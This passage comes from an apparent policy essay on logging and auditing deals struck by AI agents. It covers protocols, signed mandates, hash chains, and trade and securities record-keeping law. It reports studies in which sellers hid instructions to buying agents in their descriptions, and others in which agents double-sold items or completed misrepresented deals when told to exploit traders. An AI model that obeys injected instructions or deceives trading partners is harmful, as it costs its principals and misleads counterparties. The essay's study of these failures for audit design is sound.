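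The researchers then had some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews, spreading false warnings about competitors' food, or hiding instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions. Businesses that hid instructions often received every payment from agents running on GPT-4o or on two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the tricks. Newer models may well be more resistant. An inspector could find tricks like these by reading the business's description, if someone had saved it as it stood on the day of the sale.

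A bias toward the first offer to arrive would be harder to find. Every model showed it, choosing the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. In the least lopsided case, GPT-4.1 picked the first contractor to reply 4.5 times as often as the third. A log of the winning deal would look normal, because the evidence is in the offers the agent ignored and the times they arrived.

The choice of model can also cost people money without their noticing. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents trade the employees' belongings for a week without anyone approving the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four runs, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

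For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer each time. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The participants were colleagues trading small things, so the sums may not carry over to business. But people who don't know they got a bad deal won't complain, and an inspector looking for such cases would need to know which model each side used, which A2A's required fields don't record.

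An inspector would also want each agent's instructions, although the evidence on how much they matter is mixed. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found one instruction that mattered a great deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment, and told the agents how much each side would lose from delay. Those settings accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how the two sides split the gains. Giving an agent a number for what it loses by waiting probably affects it more than asking it to be tough.

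In 19.2% of negotiations, Liang and Xu's weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side. Mid-range models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the best models in none. An inspector could detect such a loss only by knowing what the goods cost the seller or were worth to the buyer.

Some misconduct doesn't show up in any single conversation. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated secondhand markets with 100 agents each for 30 days, then put five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%.

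The researchers caught the double promises by comparing deals with records of who owned what. If the chair supplier had 200 chairs and its agent sold all 200 to each of two firms on the same morning, each firm's log would show what looked like an honest sale. Checking a seller's claims can also require access to the product itself. *Toolflation* (2026), which studied seller agents writing descriptions of software tools, ran the tools to find out which claims were true.

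### How five protocols score on audit

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared what five protocols provide for groups of agents that make decisions together. They chose six functions: membership, structured debate, voting, preserving dissent, passing decisions to a person, and audit and replay. They drew these from research on organizations and on groups of agents, and from standards for companies.

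No protocol earned full marks for audit and replay. Full marks required tamper-evident logs from which someone could reconstruct the decision process deterministically, meaning that the same log always yields the same account. A "partial" rating meant that the specification covered some of this, and "absent" meant that it covered none.

| Protocol | Purpose | Audit and replay | Reason for the score |
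|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Partial | It keeps session state and returns structured results, but has no tamper-evident log |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Absent | An optional extension adds tracking numbers, but no tamper-evident log |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Structured messages between agents | Absent | It keeps a message history with no protection against changes |
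| Agent Network Protocol | Identity and routing | Absent | It leaves logging to whoever builds the software |
| ERC-8004 | Agents' identity and reputation | Partial | Its blockchain reveals tampering, but it doesn't define the events needed to reconstruct a decision |

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol is different from the shopping protocol with the same initials. ERC-8004 is a proposal for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. The registries would record an agent's identity and reviews of it, but not the price of the chairs.

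Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the scores involve judgment. They gave MCP partial credit for session state and structured results but gave IBM's protocol none for its message history, although these features are not very different. They assessed the specifications as of June 2026, and MCP's stateless July revision removed part of the basis for its score.

A specification's score is also weak evidence of what records a particular company keeps. Amazon's hosting service for agents comes with an audit log, so a supplier that runs its agent there could have detailed records even though A2A scores zero. Even a protocol with a perfect score would not help an inspector if the supplier deleted its logs after a week. The six functions also suit a committee of agents better than a sale, because an order for chairs doesn't involve a vote. The audit score still matters to a buyer and a seller because,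 when the protocol defines no log, each company designs its own and an inspector has to work out how the two fit together.

### The log of the chair order

Suppose the supplier's software saved everything its agent sent and received. The log might look like this, with invented times.

| Time | What A2A's fields show | What the companies wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | Message from the client | 200 chairs with adjustable arms, by January 29 |
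| 10:02:08 | Task 7f3a: "submitted" | |
| 10:02:31 | Task 7f3a: "input required" | $149 each, black or gray, February 2 at the earliest |
| 10:03:05 | Message from the client, task 7f3a | Black, February 2, $142 each |
| 10:03:40 | Task 7f3a: "authorization required" | Permission needed to charge $28,400 |
| 11:16:02 | Task 7f3a: "working" | |
| 11:16:20 | Artifact, task 7f3a | Order confirmation |
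| 11:16:21 | Task 7f3a: "completed" | |

The task identifier ties the $142 offer to the confirmation, so the supplier could not easily pass off an offer from another conversation as part of this one. The timestamps show that the request for permission came after the counter-offer. They also show a 72-minute gap, which is consistent with a person having to approve the charge. The log does not show who that person was or what she saw, because the purchasing manager gave her approval on the supplier's website.

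The times come from the supplier's own clock, and the supplier can edit its own files. An inspector can check the supplier's log against the buyer's. If both contain the same identifiers and the same words, the inspector can be fairly confident about what the agents said. If one log gives the promised delivery date as February 2 and the other as February 20, the inspector knows that one is wrong but not which.

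### What a signed mandate adds

A signed mandate in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) would fill the gap left by the manager's approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. The first shows the seller that the agent may buy these goods, and the second shows the companies handling the payment that it may spend this money. Descriptions of AP2's first version, such as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), refer to Intent and Cart Mandates instead.

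Both mandates rely on a hash, a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. With AP2, the manager's approval would work as follows:

1. The supplier signs a checkout document that lists 200 black chairs at $142, delivery on February 2 and a total of $28,400.
2. The buying agent puts the hash of that document into a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate.
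3. The manager reads the terms on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no AI model involved. Her approval produces the signatures.
4. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate, and the company that provides the payment credential checks the Payment Mandate.
5. The supplier and its payment processor each return a receipt tied to the mandate they accepted.

If the supplier later claimed the price was $149, the hash of its altered document would not match the one in the mandates. The buyer would find it just as hard to deny approving $142.

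A mandate that names a finished purchase is "closed". The manager could instead sign "open" mandates in advance, with limits such as $150 a chair, and let the agent sign the closed ones. An inspector could then see whether the agent had stayed within its authority, but could not tell from the mandates how well it had bargained, because purchases at $142 and $149 would both be within the limit.

Mandates also don't cover the conversation that led to them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one kind of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. Their main point is that an attacker doesn't need to forge a mandate. If the selling agent falsely told the buying agent that every other supplier had run out of chairs,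 the manager might approve the purchase because of that lie, and her signature would still be valid.

AP2 describes how to check mandates and receipts in a dispute, but it does not specify how long anyone must keep them or how an investigator would obtain them.

### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

Hashes can also protect the rest of the log. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every hash that follows.

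As a simple stand-in for a real hash, we can add up the numbers in the entry, add seven times the previous hash, and keep the last four digits. If the chairs arrive late, the supplier might change the promised date in its log from February 2 to February 20.

| Entry | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier quotes $149, delivery February 2 | 149 + 2 = 151 | 0151 | 0169 |
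| Buyer offers $142 | 142 + 7 × 151 = 1,199 | 1199 | 1325 |
| Supplier asks to charge $28,400 | 28,400 + 7 × 1,199 = 36,793 | 6793 | 7675 |

The supplier altered only the first entry, but the last hash no longer matches. With this toy rule, someone could easily find other numbers that give 6793. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do that. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes an extension to MCP, points out that an auditor who recomputes the chain can also detect a missing or back-dated entry.

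If the supplier holds the only copy of the chain, it could change the date and recompute every hash. To detect this, someone else must hold a copy of the last hash from before the change. The supplier's agent could send that hash to the buyer's agent at the end of each deal, or the supplier could deposit it with an outside service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a design that regularly posts hashes to a blockchain. The outsider learns nothing about the chairs from a hash, but could tell that a log ending in 7675 is not the original, which ended in 6793.

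Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, built a similar system for A2A. It saves selected records from an exchange, links related ones, hashes everything and signs the result. In 120 test runs the researchers planted a problem, such as an agent that used a skill missing from its Agent Card. Their software found every problem and raised no false alarms in 120 normal runs. They wrote the scenarios themselves and ran everything on one laptop with a small model, so they tested the method under easy conditions.

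They acknowledge that a valid record doesn't show why an agent acted, who was responsible, whether the software captured every relevant event, or whether what it captured was true. If the supplier's software never saved the message that promised February 2, the chain would still be valid even though the log was incomplete.

### What the messages leave out

Even a complete and accurate log of the chair order would leave out the supplier's instructions to its agent, the agent's reasoning and the $120 minimum price. Because the other agent's internal workings are hidden, a client also cannot verify what that agent does with data it receives, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis.

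Whether some statements are true depends on the seller's minimum price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a selling agent that offered goods at $1.95, 51% above its $1.29 minimum, and called this a "fair price". People could argue about whether that was deceptive. But if the chair supplier's agent wrote that it could not go below $142, the statement was false, and the inspector could prove it only with the supplier's internal records.

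Requiring agents to reveal such figures while they bargain would be a poor solution, because an inspector needs the minimum only afterwards. According to *Who Should Know What?* (2026), sharing exact values can help agents find a better trade, but it can also lead one side to demand more, or can prevent an agreement altogether.

An agent's written reasoning can help an inspector, but it may leave out what influenced the agent's choice. Many models write out their thinking before they act, and Wang and colleagues used such text to spot agents that had considered cheating. Rerunning the agent wouldn't reliably show why it made that choice either, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

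### Why a published format doesn't explain the contents

An inspector who knows the A2A specification can identify the parts of a message but may not understand what they mean. Suppose the buying agent had written "$142, usual terms" and the selling agent had answered "done". The inspector could tell from the specification that both messages are text, but only the two companies would know whether the usual terms give the buyer 60 days to pay, and they may disagree.

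The log may hold only a link to the order confirmation. If the supplier replaced the file a month later, an inspector could not tell from the log unless the software had also saved a copy or a hash of the original.

The amount of text also makes inspection harder. Wang and colleagues' study produced records of 357,608 calls to AI models. The researchers checked ownership and condition against inventory data, but used another AI model to judge most of what the agents had written. Inspectors would probably have to use an AI model too, and would need to check a sample of its judgments for errors. AI models can also convey information to each other that a person reading the text would miss.

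### Recording the final terms in fixed fields

The simplest improvement would be to let agents haggle in ordinary language and then have both sides sign the final terms in structured fields. An A2A extension could define these fields. A separate field for the unit would show whether "200" meant chairs or cartons.

Online checkout is moving toward signed records of deals. In a draft extension that lets UCP carry AP2 mandates, the business signs the checkout terms, and the shopping platform then signs both the terms and the business's signature. The draft treats the result as stored evidence of the customer's consent.

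Lawmakers or the companies would also have to decide whether text outside the fields counts as part of the deal. Business contracts often state that the signed document is the entire agreement, and a similar rule would stop a seller from adding a surcharge in a note. The conversation would still be worth keeping as evidence of any lies or manipulation.

Requiring agents to bargain only through fixed fields would be riskier, because a rule that looks neutral could move money from one side to the other. When Liang and Xu limited agents to numeric offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini, but sellers gained with some of Google's models.

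### Linking and proving what agents report

Fixed terms would not show whether the supplier's agent or the haulier's agent caused a delay. A2A's Traceability extension would help by attaching a shared tracking number to related tasks. An investigator with access to both companies' logs could then match the entries.

The logs would be easier to combine if they also shared a format. *Agent Flight Recorder* mentions a draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, for a common agent audit format with hash chains and optional signatures. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, would record who started each action and every agent that passed it on.

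Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, goes further and asks agents to prove what they say. An agent's important actions would pass through a separate signing service that the agent could not control. If the agent told another agent that a person had approved a refund, for example, it would attach the service's record of the approval. The receiver's software would mark the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained false claims. His system accepted ten of the false claims, while plain A2A accepted all 712. Plain A2A was bound to accept them because it doesn't check claims, and Ghosh designed both the system and the test. Each of the ten claims his system wrongly accepted described something that had really happened but no longer held, such as a software test that passed before someone changed the code. The same could happen with a haulier's date that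 was correct on Monday and wrong by Thursday.

The design also depends on an honest signing service. If the supplier ran its own, the buyer would still have to trust the supplier. An independent service would solve that problem, but it would charge fees and have access to a lot of confidential business information.

The supplier could use similar methods to put its minimum price on record without revealing it. Its software would combine the $120 figure with a long random number and write a hash of the two into the log. The random number would stop the buyer from finding the minimum by testing every likely price. In a dispute, the supplier could give a court both numbers, and the court could confirm that they matched the hash. A dishonest supplier could record a false minimum, but it would have to plan the lie before the dispute began.

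Instructions could be recorded in a similar way. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document stating an agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. The document would show an inspector what the user had asked for, but not what the agent's developer had told it to do.

### Storage and delay

Records of the messages themselves would take up very little space. The typical size of the test traces that Alshammari and colleagues saved ranged from about 9 to 196 kilobytes, depending on the scenario. At the largest of these sizes, a year's records for a company with 50,000 orders would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Ghosh's messages with evidence attached were typically 2 to 12 kilobytes.

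Checking the records is also quick. Alshammari and colleagues' software typically took 1.6 milliseconds to check a test trace and 31 milliseconds for one with 1,000 records and links, and Ghosh's took about one millisecond per message. By comparison, an AI model often takes several seconds to write a reply. Alshammari and colleagues' timings exclude creating and signing the records, so the delay during a live negotiation would be somewhat longer.

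Most of the expense would come from changing companies' software, protecting the signing keys, and keeping old keys on file so that someone could still check a signature years later. Saving instructions, reasoning and every tool's output would take more space than saving the messages alone. It would also put the supplier's minimum price and its notes on each customer in one place, which the supplier would have to guard for as long as it kept the records.

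## Which record-keeping duties already apply to automated dealing?

A2A doesn't require the chair buyer and its supplier to keep anything their agents wrote, but general business law requires both companies to keep parts of the record and gives them good reasons to keep more. Companies have much stricter duties in share trading, where computers have dealt with each other for decades.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

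Nearly every American state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute written by the Uniform Law Commission, a group of state-appointed lawyers. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, which fits the chair buyer's agent. Under West Virginia's version, printed in the legislature's *Automated transaction*, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". New York has its own statute, and a federal law from 2000 contains a similar rule.

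The buying firm therefore can't get out of a deal just because nobody there read the offer. Under the act's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results. The comments also discuss the possibility of programs that learn from experience.

A message counts as the firm's if it was the firm's act. The supplier may prove this in any way, including by showing how well its security procedure works. Here the supplier would point to the trade-account credential attached to every request. If the firm replied that a thief had stolen the credential, both sides would need login records to support their case.

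In 2024 the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that fits AI more closely. It covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning they may respond differently to the same input. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a system's action is legally attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. There is an exception when the other party should have realized that the user didn't expect the action. If the supplier's agent offered the chairs at $1.42 each, for example, the buyer might be unable to rely on the offer.

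A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's earlier model law on electronic commerce spread to more than 100 jurisdictions, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. The article also describes a new text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's later model laws.

### What a court would need to see

Neither model law requires anyone to keep a log. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* lets a company meet another law's retention duty by keeping an accurate electronic copy, and it bars courts from rejecting evidence merely because it is electronic.

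American sales law creates a practical need for records. Courts generally won't enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a signed record, or beyond the quantity the record shows. A company that ordered 200 chairs would want a confirmation showing that number in case the supplier never delivered. It would usually have four years after the breach to sue, so if it deletes its logs after six months, it may destroy its own evidence.

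The outcome of a dispute can depend on who saved the conversation, as it did in a small Canadian case. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him. A buying agent can save every message automatically, but if the company that hosts the agent keeps the messages, the shopper may never see them.

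Undoing a mistaken order requires more evidence. Suppose a transmission error turned the order for 200 chairs into one for 2,000. If the companies had agreed that both agents would confirm the total, and only the buyer's agent did, the buyer could avoid the mistaken order under the American act, provided the skipped check would have caught the error. The buyer would need records showing which agent had skipped the check.

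If the parties agreed on no such procedure, courts apply the ordinary law of mistake, which may depend on what someone knew. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), one company's program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the trading platform. The platform's operator reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, found no knowledge that would invalidate the contracts, and held the operator liable.

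That method works for a program whose author chose its fallback prices in advance. It is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because no programmer decided what the agent would say about the chairs. A court would probably look at the principal's instructions and what people at the company knew, so a transcript of the agents' conversation might not be enough.

US federal courts require a company to preserve relevant electronic information once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If the company deliberately destroys that information to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavorable to the company. The duty can cover prompts and internal logs as well as messages, but it doesn't cover anything the company deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

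### Tax, banking and business letters

American businesses must keep records that support their tax returns, generally for three years after filing. For the chair purchase, these include the invoice and proof of payment. If the buyer pays its $28,400 by wire, its bank must also keep the payment instruction for five years, under a rule for transfers of $3,000 or more. These records would show what the firm paid, but not that the supplier first asked for $149 a chair.

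Germany's commercial code goes further, requiring merchants to keep the business letters they send and receive about a transaction for six years, and invoices and similar accounting documents for eight. The rule covers electronic letters, so it probably covers the messages in which two agents settled a sale. Tax rules also forbid companies from altering such records in a way that hides the original content. German lawmakers didn't write these rules for AI, but a German chair supplier already has something close to a duty to keep records of its agent's negotiations.

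### The EU AI Act's logs

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization using the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If the chair buyer rented a high-risk agent and the host held all its logs, the host would have to keep them and the buyer might have none to keep.

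An ordinary purchasing agent, such as one that negotiates the price of office furniture, probably isn't high-risk, because it fits neither of the act's two high-risk groups. The main group covers uses such as hiring, education, policing, border control and deciding whether a person gets credit. The second covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A supplier's agent could come closer to being high-risk if it decided whether a self-employed customer could buy on credit, because it might then be judging a person's creditworthiness. An agent that hired freelancers by ranking the applicants could also come closer.

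The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The rules for AI systems on the main list were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the main list. The rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028.

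Even if the act covered the chair order, the logs it requires might not help much in a contract dispute. Lawmakers designed them for monitoring a system's safety, so a log could satisfy Article 12 without containing the $142 counter-offer. Both companies might also have lawfully deleted their logs by the time the buyer's chairs started breaking a year later.

### What brokers must keep

American stockbrokers must record each customer order on an order ticket, which shows the terms, the account, who entered the order, and when the broker received and executed it. Brokers must keep these tickets and their business communications, including internal ones, for three years. They therefore can't keep only the record of a trade and discard the messages that led to it.

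The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also regulates how brokers store electronic records. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that logs every change and can restore the original. The rule gives regulators some of the protection of a hash chain without prescribing a particular technology.

Brokers have often broken these rules by failing to save business conversations that their employees held in text messages and on WhatsApp. Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. A record-keeping law for agents would face the same problem if it covered A2A messages but not orders placed through ordinary web pages, which is how most agents now place them. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC is considering changes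 to its rules on brokers' records.

MiFID II, the EU's main securities law, requires investment firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages about client orders, even when no trade follows. They must keep the recordings for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. High-frequency traders must also keep a time-ordered record of every order they place or cancel.

EU firms' reports to regulators must identify the person or algorithm that made an investment decision inside the firm. Records of agent commerce could include a similar field identifying the model behind each agent. An inspector could use such a field to learn which algorithm made a decision, but not why.

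### How regulators follow one order across the market

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 1,000 points and regained much of the loss within minutes. Staff at two federal agencies needed nearly five months to publish their main report on this "flash crash". Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chairman, recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data that day. Exchanges kept their own audit trails, which had gaps and differed in format. Another system let regulators ask brokers about completed trades, but it left out changed or canceled orders.

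Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It now covers American stocks and listed options. Exchanges and brokers report when an order begins, moves to another firm, changes, trades or ends. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls its way of linking these reports a "daisy chain". With invented codes, the process for an order to buy 1,000 shares might go like this:

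1. Broker A receives the order from a customer and reports it as A17.
2. Broker A passes the order to Broker B with the routing code R5, and reports that A17 left as R5.
3. Broker B reports that R5 arrived and that it has numbered the order B92. It then sends B92 to an exchange as R8.
4. The exchange reports that R8 arrived and that it bought the 1,000 shares.
5. The CAT's computers match R5 with R5 and R8 with R8, then give the whole chain one identifier.

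No firm needs to see the others' records or adopt a common numbering system for its orders. Reports from both ends of each handover also expose gaps. If Broker A reports sending R5 and nobody reports receiving it, a regulator knows where to ask. But brokers have to file two reports on each handover, one from each side, and the SEC has asked whether the second is worth the cost.

The same method could trace the chair order from the buyer's agent to the supplier's and on to the haulier's, if each company recorded the identifier of the task it received alongside that of the task it sent. It would work less well for the terms, because the agents settled the price and delivery date of the chairs in free text, whereas a share order has standard fields for the security, quantity and price.

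The CAT also took a long time to build. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, but the exchanges didn't declare the system complete until July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash. Lawmakers who wanted a similar system for agents would have to expect the protocols to be replaced several times while it was being built.

### The cost of the CAT

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year. The original 2025 budget was over $248 million. The exchanges own the system through CAT LLC, whose *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) put 2026 expenses at $156.4 million after the SEC relaxed some requirements for processing and storage.

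Much of the overrun came from volume. The planners expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2026 budget is roughly $1 per million events. At the same rate, a company with 50,000 orders a year and eight log entries per order would add 40 cents to the central system's annual bill. Agent commerce would almost certainly cost more per event, because the CAT spreads its fixed costs over an enormous number of uniform records. The figure also leaves out the cost of preparing reports, which brokers pay under the CAT and which would probably be the larger burden for a small furniture supplier.

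The exchanges at first paid the full cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to share the cost with brokers, but a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025. The exchanges then drew on a reserve of $119 million, which they projected would run out by the end of September 2026. In March 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) replaced the rejected plan.

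Under the new plan, the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers each pay a third, but the CAT can't bill brokers after March 31, 2028. The American Securities Association, a trade group for smaller financial firms, has challenged this plan in court too.

### Names in the database

The original plan would have put customers' Social Security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses in the CAT. Regulators wanted to see quickly who was behind a suspicious pattern of trades, but critics feared that the government could watch people's investments without a warrant and that hackers could steal the data. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and birth years for individual Americans in February 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the personal data they already held.

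The CAT still gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers. They have to ask a broker for the person's name, which is slower, but a thief who copied the database would no longer get customers' names.

The dispute continued after the change. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the American Securities Association cited a leak of SEC case files as proof that holding personal data is risky. The leak is fair evidence about how the SEC protects sensitive files, but it was not a breach of the CAT.

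### The SEC's plan to take over

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule behind the CAT and run the system itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as they do now. The SEC aims to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* (Randall, 2026). The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the existing system continues in the meantime.

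Many of the companies that pay for the CAT support funding it through Congress instead. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Nasdaq, Cboe, Citadel and the main securities industry association among the supporters. They argue that the SEC would control costs better if the money came from its own budget. Investors might still pay, because the SEC must recover its budget through fees on exchanges, which pass them on to brokers and their customers.

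The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and clocks used only for manual orders within one second. The one-second limit would be accurate enough for the chair negotiation, which lasted over an hour.

### The chair order under each set of rules

The last three rows of this table suppose that the firm had ordered shares through a broker instead of chairs.

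| Rules | Do they cover the order? | Who keeps what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contract law | Yes | Nobody has to keep anything, but both companies may need the messages and confirmation | Usually four years after a breach, while a lawsuit is possible |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Once a company can foresee a lawsuit | That company keeps relevant messages, logs and instructions | Until the dispute ends |
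| US tax law | Yes | Each company keeps records such as the invoice and proof of payment | Generally three years after filing |
| US bank rules | If the buyer pays by wire | The buyer's bank keeps the payment instruction | Five years |
| German commercial law | If a company is a German merchant | That company keeps business letters and accounting documents | Six years for letters, eight for accounting documents |
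| EU AI Act | Probably not | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system keep the logs they control | At least six months, from December 2027 |
| US broker rules | Shares only | The broker keeps the order ticket and its communications | Three years |
| MiFID II | Shares only | The investment firm keeps orders, calls and messages | Five years, or seven on request |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Shares only | Exchanges and brokers report each step to a central database | At least five years under the original rule |

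For two American companies, nothing in the table clearly requires anyone to save the $149 quote or the agents' haggling before a dispute is expected. The purchasing manager's approval might survive as a business record, depending on how the supplier's website stored it.

### Bills that might fill the gap

No law or bill from 2026 appears to require companies to log ordinary purchases by AI agents. Under the SEC's proposal, a broker would have to report an order for shares whether a person or an AI agent placed it, but the proposal would not cover purchases of goods such as furniture.

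Canada's Bill C-22 comes closest to a record-keeping duty for other kinds of trade, but its retention rules cover only metadata held by telecommunications companies and other core providers. That metadata might show that the buyer's server contacted the supplier's at 10:03 one morning, but not that the buyer's agent offered $142 a chair.

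## Who should be able to read the records, and what would that expose?

If a law made the chair buyer and its supplier keep everything their agents wrote, lawmakers would still have to decide who may read it. That choice affects prices as well as privacy, because someone who can check the records for dishonesty may also learn the lowest price an honest supplier would accept.

### Five readers of one order

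| Reader | Wrongdoing it could detect | What it could learn that it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer and the supplier | A broken promise, an altered record, an agent that exceeded its authority | The other side's bargaining limits |
| An independent auditor | Missing records, sales of stock the supplier didn't have | What every customer pays, and what the supplier pays its haulier |
| A competition regulator | Suppliers whose prices move together | The trade secrets of a whole industry |
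| Police with a warrant | Bribery, fraud, use of stolen credentials | Deals and people unconnected with the crime |
| The public | Misleading offers, unexplained price differences | All of the above, including details useful to thieves |

The two companies need little new access, since each already has the messages. The supplier's internal records are more sensitive. If the buyer learned that the supplier would have gone as low as $120, it could hold out for that price next time, which would save it $4,400 on 200 chairs compared with paying $142. A buyer that can show it was probably lied to has a good reason to see the supplier's lowest price, but a judge should first decide that it matters to the case.

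An auditor could compare the supplier's sales with its stock and find that it had promised the same chairs to two customers, which neither customer would notice. But if one firm audits three chair suppliers and tells each what the others charge, the suppliers can fix prices without speaking to each other.

A regulator can compare logs from different companies. A single quote of $149 isn't suspicious, but if five suppliers' agents all raise their quotes from $142 to $149 within an hour, the regulator has a reason to investigate. The cause may still be innocent, such as a jump in the price of steel.

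Police who suspected that the purchasing manager took a bribe would want her instructions to the agent and the record of her approval. If an AI company hosts agents for thousands of firms, a badly drafted warrant could let investigators read other firms' negotiations as well.

Public access would create security problems even for a routine purchase like this one. The buyer's agent can approve charges up to $25,000 without asking anyone. A thief who had stolen its credentials and read about that limit would know to keep a fraudulent order just below it, at $24,900 for example. The delivery date and address would help someone steal the chairs when they arrive. Publication could also raise the price of chairs for everyone.

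### How visible prices can stop suppliers from competing

The $142 price was a private discount, so the supplier's competitors don't know about it and can't respond to it. Economists have long thought that such discounts help keep prices down in markets with few sellers, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose two suppliers together sell 200 chairs a month, and each chair costs them $120. If both charge $150, each sells 100 chairs and earns $3,000. If one quietly cuts its price to $149 and wins every order, it earns $5,800. Once its rival notices and cuts its price too, both end up charging $130, and each earns $1,000 a month from then on.

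A price cut therefore earns an extra $2,800 a month while it is secret and costs $2,000 a month afterwards. Suppose also that each supplier values a dollar earned next month at 90 cents today, because of interest and the possibility that the market will change before then. The future profits are then worth the following amounts today.

| What the supplier does | Value of its profits today |
|---|---|
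| Keeps charging $150 | $30,000 |
| Cuts its price, and the rival responds after one month | $14,800 |
| Cuts its price, and the rival responds after three months | $23,008 |
| Cuts its price, and the rival responds after six months | $32,491 |

A supplier profits from the cut only if it stays secret for about six months. With public prices, neither supplier would gain by cutting, and buyers would keep paying $150. The suppliers don't need to agree or even exchange a message, as long as each expects the other to respond.

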